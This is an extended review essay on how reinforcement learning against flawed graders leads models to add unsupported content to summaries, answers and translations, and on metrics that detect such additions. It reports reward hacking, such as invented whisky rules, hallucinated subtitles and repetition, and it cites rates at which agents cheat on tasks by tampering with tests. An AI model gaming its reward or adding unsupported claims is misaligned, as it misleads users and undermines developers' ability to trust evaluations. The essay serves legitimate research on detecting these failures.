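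Besides unsupported additions, the fabrication rate counts uncited claims that a retrieved document supports, so some of the increase could come from the agent omitting citation markers. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the separate rating for factual support also fell. The researchers built the test set themselves, but physicians who checked the automated judgments largely agreed with them (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

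### A teacher model as the grader

In speech summarization, the source is a recording. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-Modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a small model to summarize audio as well as a large model summarizes text. They used *on-policy distillation*, in which the small "student" model writes a summary of the recording and a larger "teacher", here GPT-4o in text mode, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every point in that summary. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the teacher's probabilities act as a kind of reward.

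The researchers report that the student began to produce repetitive phrases and hallucinations that the teacher scored highly, and they call this reward hacking. In their one example, a user asks which television shows came up in a conversation, and the model answers with "How to Get Away" over and over.

That example shows repetition more than invention. Repetition could score well because the teacher predicts each token from the preceding text, and once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, another repetition becomes likely. Similarly, later mentions of an invented name could score well once the first is in the text. The paper doesn't test this, and it reports no hallucination rate for any stage of training.

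The paper does report an overall quality score from GPT-4.1, which compared each summary with the transcript. Distillation raised this score from 4.97 to 6.05 on one set of English meetings and from 5.14 to 5.75 on another, even though the researchers say hallucinations became more frequent. On recordings in other languages, the score fell from 5.14 to 4.93.

Ling and colleagues then added a round of DPO, using GPT-4.1 to choose the better of two summaries. Scores rose on all three test sets, and the researchers credit this step with reducing hallucinations. If they are right, preference training can reduce additions when the grader favors summaries without them. However, GPT-4.1 also scored the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect a better fit to its preferences.

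### How much length explains

Reinforcement learning often makes outputs longer, and longer outputs have more room for mistakes. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers correlated scores on the presence criteria with other measurements over the course of training, comparing each prompt only with itself so that hard prompts would not distort the result. The correlation was 0.53 with length, 0.44 with the total number of claims and 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims, but −0.01 with the error rate (the share of claims that were incorrect).

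So the model that satisfied more presence criteria made more false claims mainly because it made more claims. These correlations give little evidence that training on the rubric lowered its accuracy per claim.

An answer with more claims is more likely to contain a false one, even if the error rate per claim stays the same. Suppose a tenth of all claims are false and errors are independent. An answer with 10 claims then has a 65% chance of containing at least one false claim. If the number of claims rises to 28, about the same proportional increase as in the experiment, the chance is 95%. A doctor who acts on everything in the longer answer is therefore worse off.

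The choice of remedy depends on why errors rise. If they rise only because answers get longer, limiting length should help. If the model becomes less faithful per claim, a shorter answer can still contain many unsupported claims.

The medical agent fabricated a larger share of its claims, which longer evidence summaries would not explain unless the extra claims were fabricated more often than the rest. The captioning study similarly accounts for length by counting absent objects as a share of all objects mentioned. For the passage questions and the speech summaries, nobody has published a breakdown that would show whether unsupported content grew because outputs got longer or because a larger share of their claims was unsupported.

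### Hacks and side effects

The table applies the three conditions for reward hacking to each study.

| Study | Did additions or errors increase? | Did the grader favour them? | Did the goal improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions (2018) | Yes | Probably, when guesses were likely | Unclear |
| Reddit summaries, over-optimized (2020) | In examples | Yes, in examples | No |
| *FLAME* (2024) | Yes, false claims | Indirectly, through length and detail | Instruction following did, accuracy often didn't |
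| Passage questions (2024) | In examples | People accepted more wrong answers | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Yes, false claims | Indirectly, through presence criteria | No, according to rubric-free judges |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No, it ignored them | Answers did, evidence got worse |
| Ling and colleagues | Reported without a count | Reported without a count | Overall quality did on two of three test sets |

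None of these studies clearly meets all three conditions and also includes a count of unsupported additions. The passage-question study has the right kind of task and shows that human approval and accuracy diverged, but it doesn't count unsupported additions. The rubric study has the counts and an independent judgment of quality, but no source.

The medical agent is the best-measured case, but it fails the second condition. Its grader scored only the final answer, so adding a made-up claim to the evidence summary could not raise the reward. The increase in fabrication is better described as a side effect of not scoring the evidence. One could argue that the agent still exploited a gap, since the developers wanted supported answers but the reward didn't require support. That would count as reward hacking under a looser definition.

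If a grader rewards unsupported additions, developers have to find out which features it favors (length, detail, a confident tone) and stop rewarding them. If it neither rewards nor penalizes additions, developers have to add a check to the reward. Removing all evidence checks from the full MedAgent-R1 reward, while keeping its terms for relevant and economical searching, brought fabrication back up to 28.5%. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to restore the checks.

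### From small models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Mahmoud and colleagues report the comparison with rubric-free judges only for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the main MedAgent-R1 results use the same model. Larger models contain more knowledge, so fewer of their answers have to be guesses. In the same search setup as the medical agent, GPT-4o had a fabrication rate of 8.8%, about half that of the small model before reinforcement learning.

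Findings about language models also go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each result and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of the period. By this measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger.

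The high rate of fabricated references is among the findings that no longer hold. In a 2023 study, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invent any. Hallucinations in niche domains have declined but not disappeared. Both problems are mostly failures of factuality, and a model that no longer makes up references can still add a sentence that its source doesn't support, as recent models did in the clinical-trial summaries that Williams evaluated.

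The incentives also persist. Queen and Zou found that model judges still prefer longer answers, though less than before, and that their preference for their own outputs has grown stronger. This self-preference is a concern for developers who train a generator with a grader from the same model family, because the grader may penalize too lightly the kind of addition that the generator tends to make.

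Current models vary widely in how readily they exploit a flawed reward. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although all three came out within a week of each other. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

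Cheating on a task and adding a plausible sentence to a summary are different behaviours, so a model could avoid one and still do the other. An agent that cheats usually has to do something recognizably wrong, such as tampering with a test, which developers can look for and penalize. An added sentence about shorter waiting times looks like ordinary good writing. The low scores at the top of the tracker are therefore weak evidence about additions, but the spread in scores makes it unwise to generalize from one developer's models to another's.

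Neither the Stanford study nor the tracker compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. A developer could halve the rate of unsupported additions through better pretraining, then lose part of that gain by training with a poorly designed reward, and the released model would still look better than the previous one. Only the developer has the intermediate checkpoints needed to detect the loss.

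## Machine translation: added content and the scores that miss it

A translation should convey everything in its source and nothing else. A summary, by contrast, can leave things out, and people may disagree about how much background an answer should include. If the German source reads "Die Klinik öffnete im Mai", then the translation "The clinic opened in May and has shortened waiting times" contains an error, even if waiting times did fall. Annotation guidelines have a category for such errors. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) defines an "addition" as a word or phrase in the translation that is not present in the source.

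Many machine-learning papers call added content *over-translation*. But Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) point out in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* that in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard scheme for marking translation errors, the term refers only to wording that is too specific, such as "poodle" where the source has "dog".

Translation also has borderline cases. "Der Bundestag tagte heute" might become "The Bundestag, the German parliament, met today", because English readers may not know what the Bundestag is. Translators call this *explicitation*, and good translators do it on purpose. Subtitles and advertisements also call for free translation, in which few words correspond one to one. But the range of borderline cases is narrower than in summaries, and it does not include the added waiting times.

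### How quality-estimation models score a translation

*Quality estimation* scores a translation by comparing it with the source, without a human reference translation. It is attractive as a reward because developers can train on any text in the source language without paying someone to translate it first.

COMETKiwi, a widely used quality-estimation model from 2022, combines two neural networks that take the source and the translation as input. Its developers trained both on people's overall ratings of machine translations, and also trained one to label individual words as OK or BAD. Google's MetricX is a large multilingual language model fine-tuned to predict human ratings. The 2024 version takes the source followed by the translation and outputs one number between −25 (worst) and 0 (best).

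Neither model has a separate step that counts unsupported words. How much an extra clause lowers the score depends on what the model learned from the ratings, which contain few examples of additions because annotators find omissions more often. A translation with a fluent addition still reads well and covers every part of the source, so a model that has mostly learned to detect missing or garbled content may deduct very little.

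Challenge sets can test this directly. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in *ACES*, gave metrics pairs of translations of the same source, one good and one with a known error. The score for each type of error is

τ = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses),

where a win means that the metric scored the good translation higher, and a tie counts as a loss. A perfect metric gets 1, and one that wins half the time gets 0.

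| Metric | Needs a reference translation? | Additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.872 | 0.754 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.742 | 0.427 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.536 | 0.918 |
| xCOMET (reference-free ensemble) | No | 0.277 | 0.754 |
| MetricX-23 (reference-free) | No | 0.045 | 0.678 |
| GEMBA-MQM | No | 0.037 | 0.281 |
| Average of all metrics | | 0.232 | 0.639 |

The reference-free MetricX gave a higher score to the translation without the addition only about 52% of the time, but to the translation without the omission about 84% of the time. COMETKiwi did much better, at about 77% for additions and 96% for omissions.

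BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, beat every learned quality-estimation model at detecting additions. Extra words lower the share of the output that matches the reference, so BLEU penalizes them. But it also penalizes good paraphrases, and it scored worse overall than every other metric except a random baseline.

Two *error-span metrics*, xCOMET and GEMBA-MQM, did poorly on additions, although such metrics should be better suited to finding them because they mark specific words as errors. xCOMET is trained jointly to mark errors and predict an overall score, while GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to list errors. The largest single xCOMET model scored −0.119, meaning that it gave a higher score to the translation with the addition more often than not. These results concern only the overall scores. The marked spans might still be useful, but a reward usually consists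 of the score.

ACES has a separate "overtranslation" category, which uses the word in the MQM sense. The reference-free MetricX scored 0.772 in that category, but treating this as a score for additions would wrongly suggest that the problem of detecting them is solved.

Another ACES test treats an addition as correct. The German source says only that the air in the house was cooler than in the apartment. The "good" translation adds that this was because the apartment had a broken air conditioner, and the "incorrect" one adds that it was because the house had one. The test measures common sense, as intended, but a metric can pass it by scoring a plausible addition above an implausible one.

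### Invented rules for drinking whisky

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to use quality estimation as a training reward. The generator produced eight translations of each source sentence and was then trained on the one that COMET-QE-DA, an older metric related to COMETKiwi, scored highest. The researchers checked the results with BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human reference and was not part of the reward.

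The experiments covered two generators, each on one set of common language pairs and one set of rarer ones. In three of these four setups, the reward rose while BLEURT fell, in some cases after improving at first.

In one of their examples, the reward model gave a translation a higher score when it included added content. The source is a Chinese heading, correctly translated as "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", which scored 2.84. The same translation followed by five made-up rules, including never to drink alone, scored 5.60. The studies of human votes and citations included no such direct comparison. The whisky heading is only one example, though, and its final colon suggests that a list will follow.

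In the worst setup, BLEURT dropped from 59.4 to 41.4, mostly because the generator started writing in the wrong language rather than because it added content. But COMET, which also uses a reference but belongs to the same family of metrics as the reward, rose from 71.2 to 73.6, so a developer who checked only COMET would have concluded that the run had gone well.

He and colleagues then rejected every translation that was in the wrong language or whose length relative to the source fell outside a set range. With this rule, the worst setup reached a BLEURT score of 65.9, above its starting point. In a separate comparison, professional translators rated 92.5% of the new English–Chinese translations and 87.3% of the Chinese–English translations at least as good as those from the starting model. So quality estimation can be a useful reward once the crudest exploits are blocked.

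The researchers acknowledge that their rule does not catch hallucinations in general. A length limit will reject a heading followed by five rules, but a long sentence with an added phrase can easily stay within the allowed range.

### Subtitles for lines that nobody spoke

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a case in which a length limit would probably have failed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Chat to translate Chinese video subtitles into English, using a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred translation came from GPT-4o and the rejected one from Qwen before this training. The reward model told the two apart with 99.5% accuracy.

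The reward rose steadily during training with GRPO, but the resulting translations were worse than those of a model trained to imitate GPT-4o's translations. The generator had begun to add content that was not in the source text, and the reward model gave some of these outputs high scores. The researchers saw no significant abnormality in length. Perhaps the additions were short, or they replaced content that the generator left out.

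The 99.5% figure, which Li and colleagues attribute to the uniformity of the data, should have been a warning. If GPT-4o and the small model differed consistently in style, the reward model could tell which one wrote a translation without checking it against the Chinese. Its training never required it to compare two translations that differed only by an invented line. As the generator changed, its outputs also grew less like the "weak" examples that the reward model had learned to reject.

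The problem eventually showed up in scores from GPT-4o, which was used as a separate judge. By those scores, the gap between the generator's translations and the strong ones narrowed at first and then widened again, while the reward model's scores kept improving.

The paper does not report how often the generator invented text, which would have been fairly simple to measure. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a *hallucination rate* as the share of source sentences whose translation reaches a set threshold on a hallucination score. Comparing that rate before and after training would have shown whether the generator invented text often or only in a few memorable outputs.

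The proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model on the generator's latest translations after every round. This helped at first, with GPT-4o's accuracy rating rising from 2.69 after the first round to 3.28 after the second, but the rating fell to 3.06 after the third. COMETKiwi scores rose each time, from 65.22 to 66.27 to 66.49, so they did not reflect the third-round decline. GPT-4o is not a neutral judge, since it also wrote the translations the generator was supposed to match, but there is no obvious reason its ratings would become stricter between rounds.

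### Translations that were already too long

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used MetricX-24 as the reward to improve translation into less common languages. They trained their main generator, the open multilingual model LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, with GRPO on about a thousand language directions. They call their final method WALAR.

With MetricX as the only reward, 92% of the outputs ended up in the wrong language. The researchers therefore gave the minimum reward to any output that failed an automatic language check. They also found several kinds of unsupported addition that MetricX penalized only lightly:

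- An English sentence about two sports bodies that want to make gymnastics safe gained a Chinese clause saying that athletes could then concentrate on training and competition without worrying about safety. It scored −2.05.
- A sentence about the doctor who discovered a form of drug-resistant tuberculosis gained a Spanish sentence about which medicines the disease requires. It scored −3.11.
- In a French sentence, workers must obey instructions "without questioning them". The German version has them obey without arbitrarily changing the instructions or refusing to carry them out. It scored −0.29, which is nearly perfect.

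The gymnastics clause follows naturally, and a reader who can't see the English would never suspect it. The German example is arguably just a loose translation. The paper does not give MetricX scores for correct translations of the same sentences, so the examples show that outputs with additions can score well, but not how much the additions lowered their scores. xCOMET seems to have been more sensitive on the gymnastics sentence, giving the version with the addition 81 out of 100, compared with 98 for a translation into Korean instead of Chinese.

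The paper's figures on length at first seem to show that the reward made the generator add more:

| | Average length in tokens | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83.0 | 7.7% |
| MetricX alone | 40.0 | 92.4% |
| MetricX and language check | 79.1 | 4.0% |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 65.2 | 4.4% |
| Human reference translations | 62.0 | 0% |

Translations trained with MetricX and the language check were 27% longer than the references. But the model had written even longer ones before the training, 34% longer than the references. The reward failed to remove the excess, and the table gives no evidence that it created any. (The 40 tokens for MetricX alone mean little, because nearly all those outputs were in the wrong language and languages differ in how many tokens they need.)

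The kind of excess text could still have changed without affecting the average length. A few outputs that repeat the same text many times can raise an average a lot, so the original model may have produced occasional long repetitions and the trained one frequent short additions. Some evidence points to a change for the worse. For translations out of the seven languages the researchers focused on, training with MetricX and the language check lowered spBLEU, a multilingual version of BLEU, from 15.7 to 12.4, while xCOMET rose from 65.7 to 70.8.

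Liu and colleagues blame over-translation for the drop in spBLEU. That is plausible, but spBLEU also falls when a model paraphrases more. *Translation with Thought* (2026) similarly reports that BLEU fell while the semantic reward rose, and attributes this to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. WALAR's evidence does not include a count of additions, so it does not establish that additions became more common during training.

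### Counting aligned words

To reduce both additions and omissions, WALAR includes a reward for *word alignment*. A multilingual model turns each word of the source and the translation into a vector. The method pairs a source word with a translated word if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. With A for the number of pairs, m for the number of source words and n for the number of translated words,

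- precision P = A / n,
- recall R = A / m,
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2A / (m + n).

Additions lower precision and omissions lower recall. "Die Klinik öffnete im Mai" has five words, and so does "The clinic opened in May". If all five pair up, P, R and F1 are all 1. The clause "and has shortened waiting times" adds five words with no partner, which lowers P to 5/10 and F1 to 10/15, or 0.67. (The actual method counts tokens, so real numbers would differ slightly.)

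WALAR multiplies F1 by 20 and adds the result to the MetricX score, so the extra clause would lower the combined score by 6.7 points. In the gymnastics example, MetricX's deductions for the translation totaled only 2.05 points.

Adding this term reduced the average length from 79 to 65 tokens and raised spBLEU from 12.4 to 18.1. Human annotators preferred the final model to the original in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and 51% of English–Kannada cases, and rated the two as equally good in another 34% and 39%, respectively.

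The researchers also varied the weight of the alignment term on a separate set of sentences. Without the term, the average MetricX score was −4.38 and spBLEU was 12.9. At the chosen weight of 20, MetricX worsened to −5.27 and spBLEU improved to 19.7. A developer who used MetricX to choose between these models would have picked the one without the alignment term, which protects against additions.

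Word alignment can also miss unsupported additions, because it checks whether words match between the source and the translation, not whether the source supports each claim. In "The clinic opened in May, when clinics usually open", most words in the added claim resemble words in the source, so many of them could be aligned. Copying source words outright also earns a high alignment score, and Liu and colleagues had to detect and mask mixed-language passages to stop the generator from exploiting this.

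The method also gives good translations low scores. The Bundestag sentence has four words in German and seven in the English version with the explanation, so its precision is about 4/7, not much better than for the invented waiting times. The problem is worse with idioms. The German "ich verstand nur Bahnhof" literally means "I only understood train station", which makes no sense in English but aligns almost perfectly, while a good translation, "it was all Greek to me", hardly aligns at all. Giving alignment too much weight in training would presumably make translations stiff and literal, and at a weight of 25, WALAR's scores did fall on all three metrics the researchers used.

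### Deleting a phrase to see whether it belongs

Vamvas and Sennrich test for additions with a method called *contrastive conditioning*, which needs only an ordinary translation model. For the clinic sentence, the model would work in reverse, from English to German:

1. Give the model the full English translation and compute how probable it finds the original German sentence.
2. Delete a phrase from the English, such as "and has shortened waiting times", and compute the probability of the same German sentence again.
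3. If the probability goes up, flag the phrase as a likely addition.

The idea is that a model that reads about waiting times expects to find them in the German, so the real German sentence looks less probable than it should. With X for the source and Y for the translation, the score is the average log-probability of the source's tokens:

score(X | Y) = (1 / |X|) Σ log p(xᵢ | Y, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A parser identifies candidate phrases to delete, each a complete grammatical unit that contains a noun, verb, number or other content word. The method could therefore miss an addition scattered across a sentence.

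On real machine translations, the method was much worse at finding additions than omissions. For English–German, annotators had marked an addition in only 4.0% of the sentences it flagged for additions (its precision), and it found 15.0% of the sentences with additions. For Chinese–English, the figures were 1.7% and 40.6%. Precision for omissions was 22.3% for English–German and 25.8% for Chinese–English. A model trained specifically on artificial additions also did badly, with precision of 6.9% and 4.3%, and it found fewer than 5% of the additions in either language pair.

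Language experts then reviewed the flagged phrases. Only 2.3% of those flagged as additions in English–German and 1.2% in Chinese–English were actually additions, though 7.4% and 12.0% contained some kind of translation error. Differences in grammar between the languages caused some of the false alarms. A few of the flagged phrases contained real errors that all three original annotators had missed.

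These numbers are poor partly because additions were rare in the test data. Suppose a detector catches 40% of additions and wrongly flags 10% of clean sentences. If 1 sentence in 200 has an addition, about 2% of its flags will be correct, but if training has raised the rate to 1 in 5, half of them will be. A detector that is useless for correcting individual sentences could therefore still pick up a large increase during training, as long as the false alarm rate stays about the same.

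Contrastive conditioning cannot distinguish legitimate explicitation from unsupported additions either. Deleting "the German parliament" would probably make the source "Der Bundestag tagte heute" more likely, so the method would flag this helpful explanation as well as the invented clause.

### Measuring how much the source contributes

Another approach examines the translation model's internal computations. The model predicts each word from the source and the words it has already generated. ALTI+, which Dale and colleagues applied to hallucinated translations in 2023, estimates the share of each prediction that comes from the source by tracing how information passes through the network's layers. A low average share suggests that the model has stopped using the source and is continuing its own text.

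*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) notes that source-contribution measures, and methods that compare the overall meaning of the source and the translation, detect severe cases in which the output is detached from the source. A short addition to an otherwise accurate translation is harder to detect. If a forty-word sentence gains a five-word phrase, the other forty words dominate the average. The added phrase may also depend heavily on the source, because the word "clinic" probably led the model to mention waiting times. Source-contribution measures estimate how much the source influenced the output, not whether it supports the added claim.

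## Entailment-based metrics

Entailment-based metrics estimate directly whether the source supports the output. They use models built for *natural language inference* (NLI). An NLI model reads two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and estimates the probabilities that the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). When the model checks a summary, the premise is the source or a piece of it, and the hypothesis is usually one sentence of the summary.

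### From sentence pairs to a score

Most of these metrics follow the same steps:

1. Split the source into passages d₁, …, dₘ and the output into sentences s₁, …, sₙ.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair to get E(dᵢ, sⱼ), the probability that passage dᵢ entails sentence sⱼ.
3. For each output sentence, keep the value from the best passage: support(sⱼ) = maxᵢ E(dᵢ, sⱼ).
4. Combine these values into one score, using either the mean, (1/n) Σⱼ support(sⱼ), or the minimum, minⱼ support(sⱼ).

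Suppose the output is the clinic summary with the invented sentence about waiting times. The entailment probabilities might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Source sentence | "The clinic opened in May." | "It has twelve beds." | "It has shortened waiting times in the district." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in May. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| It has twelve beds. | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
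| Two nurses work at night. | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The mean is (0.97 + 0.95 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.65, and the minimum is 0.03. With a pass mark of 0.5, a common default, a summary that is one-third invented passes if it is scored by the mean but fails if it is scored by the minimum.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) used the mean in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*. They reasoned that one source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence, which justifies the maximum in step 3. They also reasoned that every summary sentence should have support, which fits the minimum better than the mean.

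### Why contradictions are not enough

The source doesn't mention waiting times, so an NLI model should label that sentence neutral. It might assign probabilities of 0.03 to entailment, 0.95 to neutral and 0.02 to contradiction when the premise is "The clinic opened in May". If the summary had said "It has two beds", the model might assign a probability of 0.96 to contradiction when the premise is the source sentence about twelve beds. A metric that counts only contradictions would catch the wrong number of beds but miss the claim about waiting times. Falke and colleagues note in a footnote that information absent from the document is neutral in NLI terms, but that a summary still shouldn't contain it.

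In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained versions of their metric on different combinations of the three probabilities. The version using only entailment reached 74.4% balanced accuracy, and the one using only contradiction reached 72.5%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of faithful outputs a metric accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it catches. These similar results don't show that contradiction scores can find additions, because the benchmark pooled all kinds of error, and the metric learned to combine the probabilities by training on artificial errors, none of which were additions.

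Some metrics use both probabilities. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) subtracts the highest contradiction probability from the highest entailment probability. A supported claim scores close to 1, a contradicted one close to −1, and an addition close to 0, so a reviewer can tell contradictions from additions.

### How averaging hides an addition

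The mean sentence score becomes less sensitive to each addition as outputs get longer. If every supported sentence scores 0.96 and an addition scores 0.03, a faithful 20-sentence summary averages 0.96 and one with a single addition averages 0.91. The mean can even rise as the number of additions grows. A 10-sentence summary with two additions averages 0.77, but a 20-sentence summary with three averages 0.82. Reinforcement learning often makes outputs longer, so the mean can hide an increase in additions during training.

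The minimum sentence score has the opposite problem, because one checker error can make a faithful summary fail. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences and these errors are independent, a faithful 20-sentence summary has a 64% chance of containing at least one rejected sentence.

Laban and colleagues got 72.1% balanced accuracy when they averaged the sentence scores and 68.8% when they took the minimum. But their summaries usually had three sentences or fewer, so averaging was unlikely to hide one low score.

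As a compromise, Oukelmoun and colleagues use the geometric mean, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. They also flag the response if any claim scores zero or less. An addition can still go undetected if its entailment probability is slightly higher than its contradiction probability. Suppose an addition scores 0.02 and every other claim scores 0.9. A response with three claims in total then gets a hallucination score of 0.75, well above the cut-off of 0.5, but one with ten claims gets 0.38 and passes.

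Not splitting the text at all is worse, because the dilution then happens inside the model. In an example from Laban and colleagues, an NLI model that read a whole article and a whole three-sentence summary gave a 0.91 probability of entailment. Checked separately, the third sentence had a support score of only 0.04. On news summaries, Oukelmoun and colleagues found that a whole-text check caught 52% of the unfaithful ones, while their claim-by-claim method caught 96% to 100%. The claim-by-claim method also raised more false alarms, with 58% to 64% of its flags correct, compared with 83% for the whole-text check. It also cut the source into smaller pieces, which may explain some of the gain in detection.

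### Early models and artificial errors

The first attempts with off-the-shelf NLI models went badly. Falke and colleagues had five of them choose among alternative summaries of news articles. On a development sample, the summarizer's first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. BERT, the strongest of the five, reduced this to 28.0%, but two of the others increased it. When the researchers used ESIM, another of the five, on 100 new articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, though a difference of three summaries could be chance.

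They also built a simpler test of 373 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence for the same source sentence. ESIM scored the incorrect sentence higher in 32.4% of pairs, and people chose it in 16.1%. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) later improved on these results with harder training examples, and *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) did so by judging each grammatical link between words separately.

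*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced FactCC, a model trained on about a million artificial examples instead of NLI data. The researchers automatically altered sentences from news articles, labelling paraphrases as correct and sentences with a swapped name, number or pronoun, or an added or removed "not", as incorrect. FactCC checked each summary sentence against the whole article. It reached 74% balanced accuracy on 503 hand-labelled sentences, while the same base model trained on NLI or fact-checking data reached about 52%.

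That comparison has little to do with additions. None of the changes inserted new content, since even the swapped names and numbers came from the same article. The data for the rival models also excluded all neutral examples, so those models were never trained on claims that the source neither supported nor contradicted.

The gap showed up when Laban and colleagues tested FactCC on six datasets. It scored 75.9% on its own dataset but only 57.6% on the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues, where most of the errors were additions. Guessing would score 50%. The *SummaC* metric that averages the highest entailment probabilities scored 58.4% on the BBC summaries. A crude check for names in the summary that don't appear in the article scored 63.3% there, although it came last on the benchmark as a whole. The best *SummaC* metric, which learned to use the full spread of entailment probabilities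 rather than only the highest, scored 66.4%. These figures date from 2021 and describe models that are now obsolete, but they show that a good average over many kinds of error can conceal a poor score on additions.

### Training data with missing support

By 2022, larger models had made NLI more competitive. *TRUE* (2022) put datasets from several tasks into one format and found that large NLI models and question-answering methods both did well across them and had complementary strengths. In 2023, Zha and colleagues introduced AlignScore, a much smaller model trained on 4.7 million examples from several related tasks.

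*MiniCheck* (2024) used only 35,000 examples, but the 14,000 synthetic ones were designed around missing support. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and other versions that each left out one sentence.

Two sentences could together support the claim "The clinic takes patients on Saturdays": "The clinic takes patients whenever its pharmacy is open" and "The pharmacy is open on Saturdays". If the document leaves out the second, the claim becomes an unsupported addition, even though nothing in the document contradicts it. *MiniCheck* also merged the neutral and contradiction labels in its ordinary NLI examples into "unsupported". Training this way encourages a checker to detect missing evidence as well as conflicting evidence.

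*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of human-labelled claims and source documents from ten datasets, mostly based on language model output. On the 2024 test, the paper's largest model, with 770 million parameters, scored within a point of GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost.

### Decision models and prompted judges

The most common alternative to training a checker is to prompt a language model. With the prompt in *ThinknCheck* (2026), the model decides whether a document entails a claim, using only facts in the document, and writes brief reasoning followed by YES or NO. Most studies that use language models as verifiers prompt them this way, with a few examples at most and no special training, according to *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026).

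Small models can be erratic in this role. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a score of 0.418 for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and attributes the low score to a prompt that was not tuned for that model. Strong models are more dependable. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) gave a frontier model one instruction and a sample of 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and it reached 79.6% balanced accuracy.

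*Decision models* held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026. These models answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The best of them, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45%. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, scored 79.51% by combining two decision models with the frontier model. It counts evidence against a claim only if two of the three agree. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the two systems are effectively tied.

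These averages cover eleven datasets because the benchmark's maintainers added one after the 2024 paper. The table compares old and new systems on the original ten.

| Checker | Tested | Average balanced accuracy, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 11-billion-parameter NLI model from the *TRUE* project | 2024 | 61.0% |
| *SummaC*, highest value then mean | 2024 | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 2024 | 70.4% |
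| *MiniCheck*, largest model | 2024 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 2024 | 75.3% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7% |

Scores have risen by about three points in the two and a half years since GPT-4. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024 and nimble-v4-max scored 60.4% in 2026. Language models improved greatly over that period, so debatable human labels may partly explain the low scores. The labels are also public, and Hobbs and Hinson point out that any of the tested models could have seen them in training.

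Balanced accuracy also averages two rates that matter differently here: how often a metric accepts supported claims and how often it catches unsupported ones. One of the decision models in GauntletScore, used alone, accepted 89% of supported claims but caught only 67% of unsupported ones. The combined system accepted 82% and caught 77%. On long news articles with multi-sentence summaries, the decision model alone caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, and the combined system caught 33. More than half of the cases that only the combined system got right depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time, so dilution is evidently still a problem for 2026 models.

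### Support from several places

A checker that compares a claim with one source sentence at a time will wrongly reject claims that need two. "The clinic has more beds than night nurses" follows from the second and third sentences of the source together, but is neutral to each one alone. "The twelve-bed clinic opened in May" is ordinary condensing, but it also draws on two sentences and could score almost as low as the invented waiting times.

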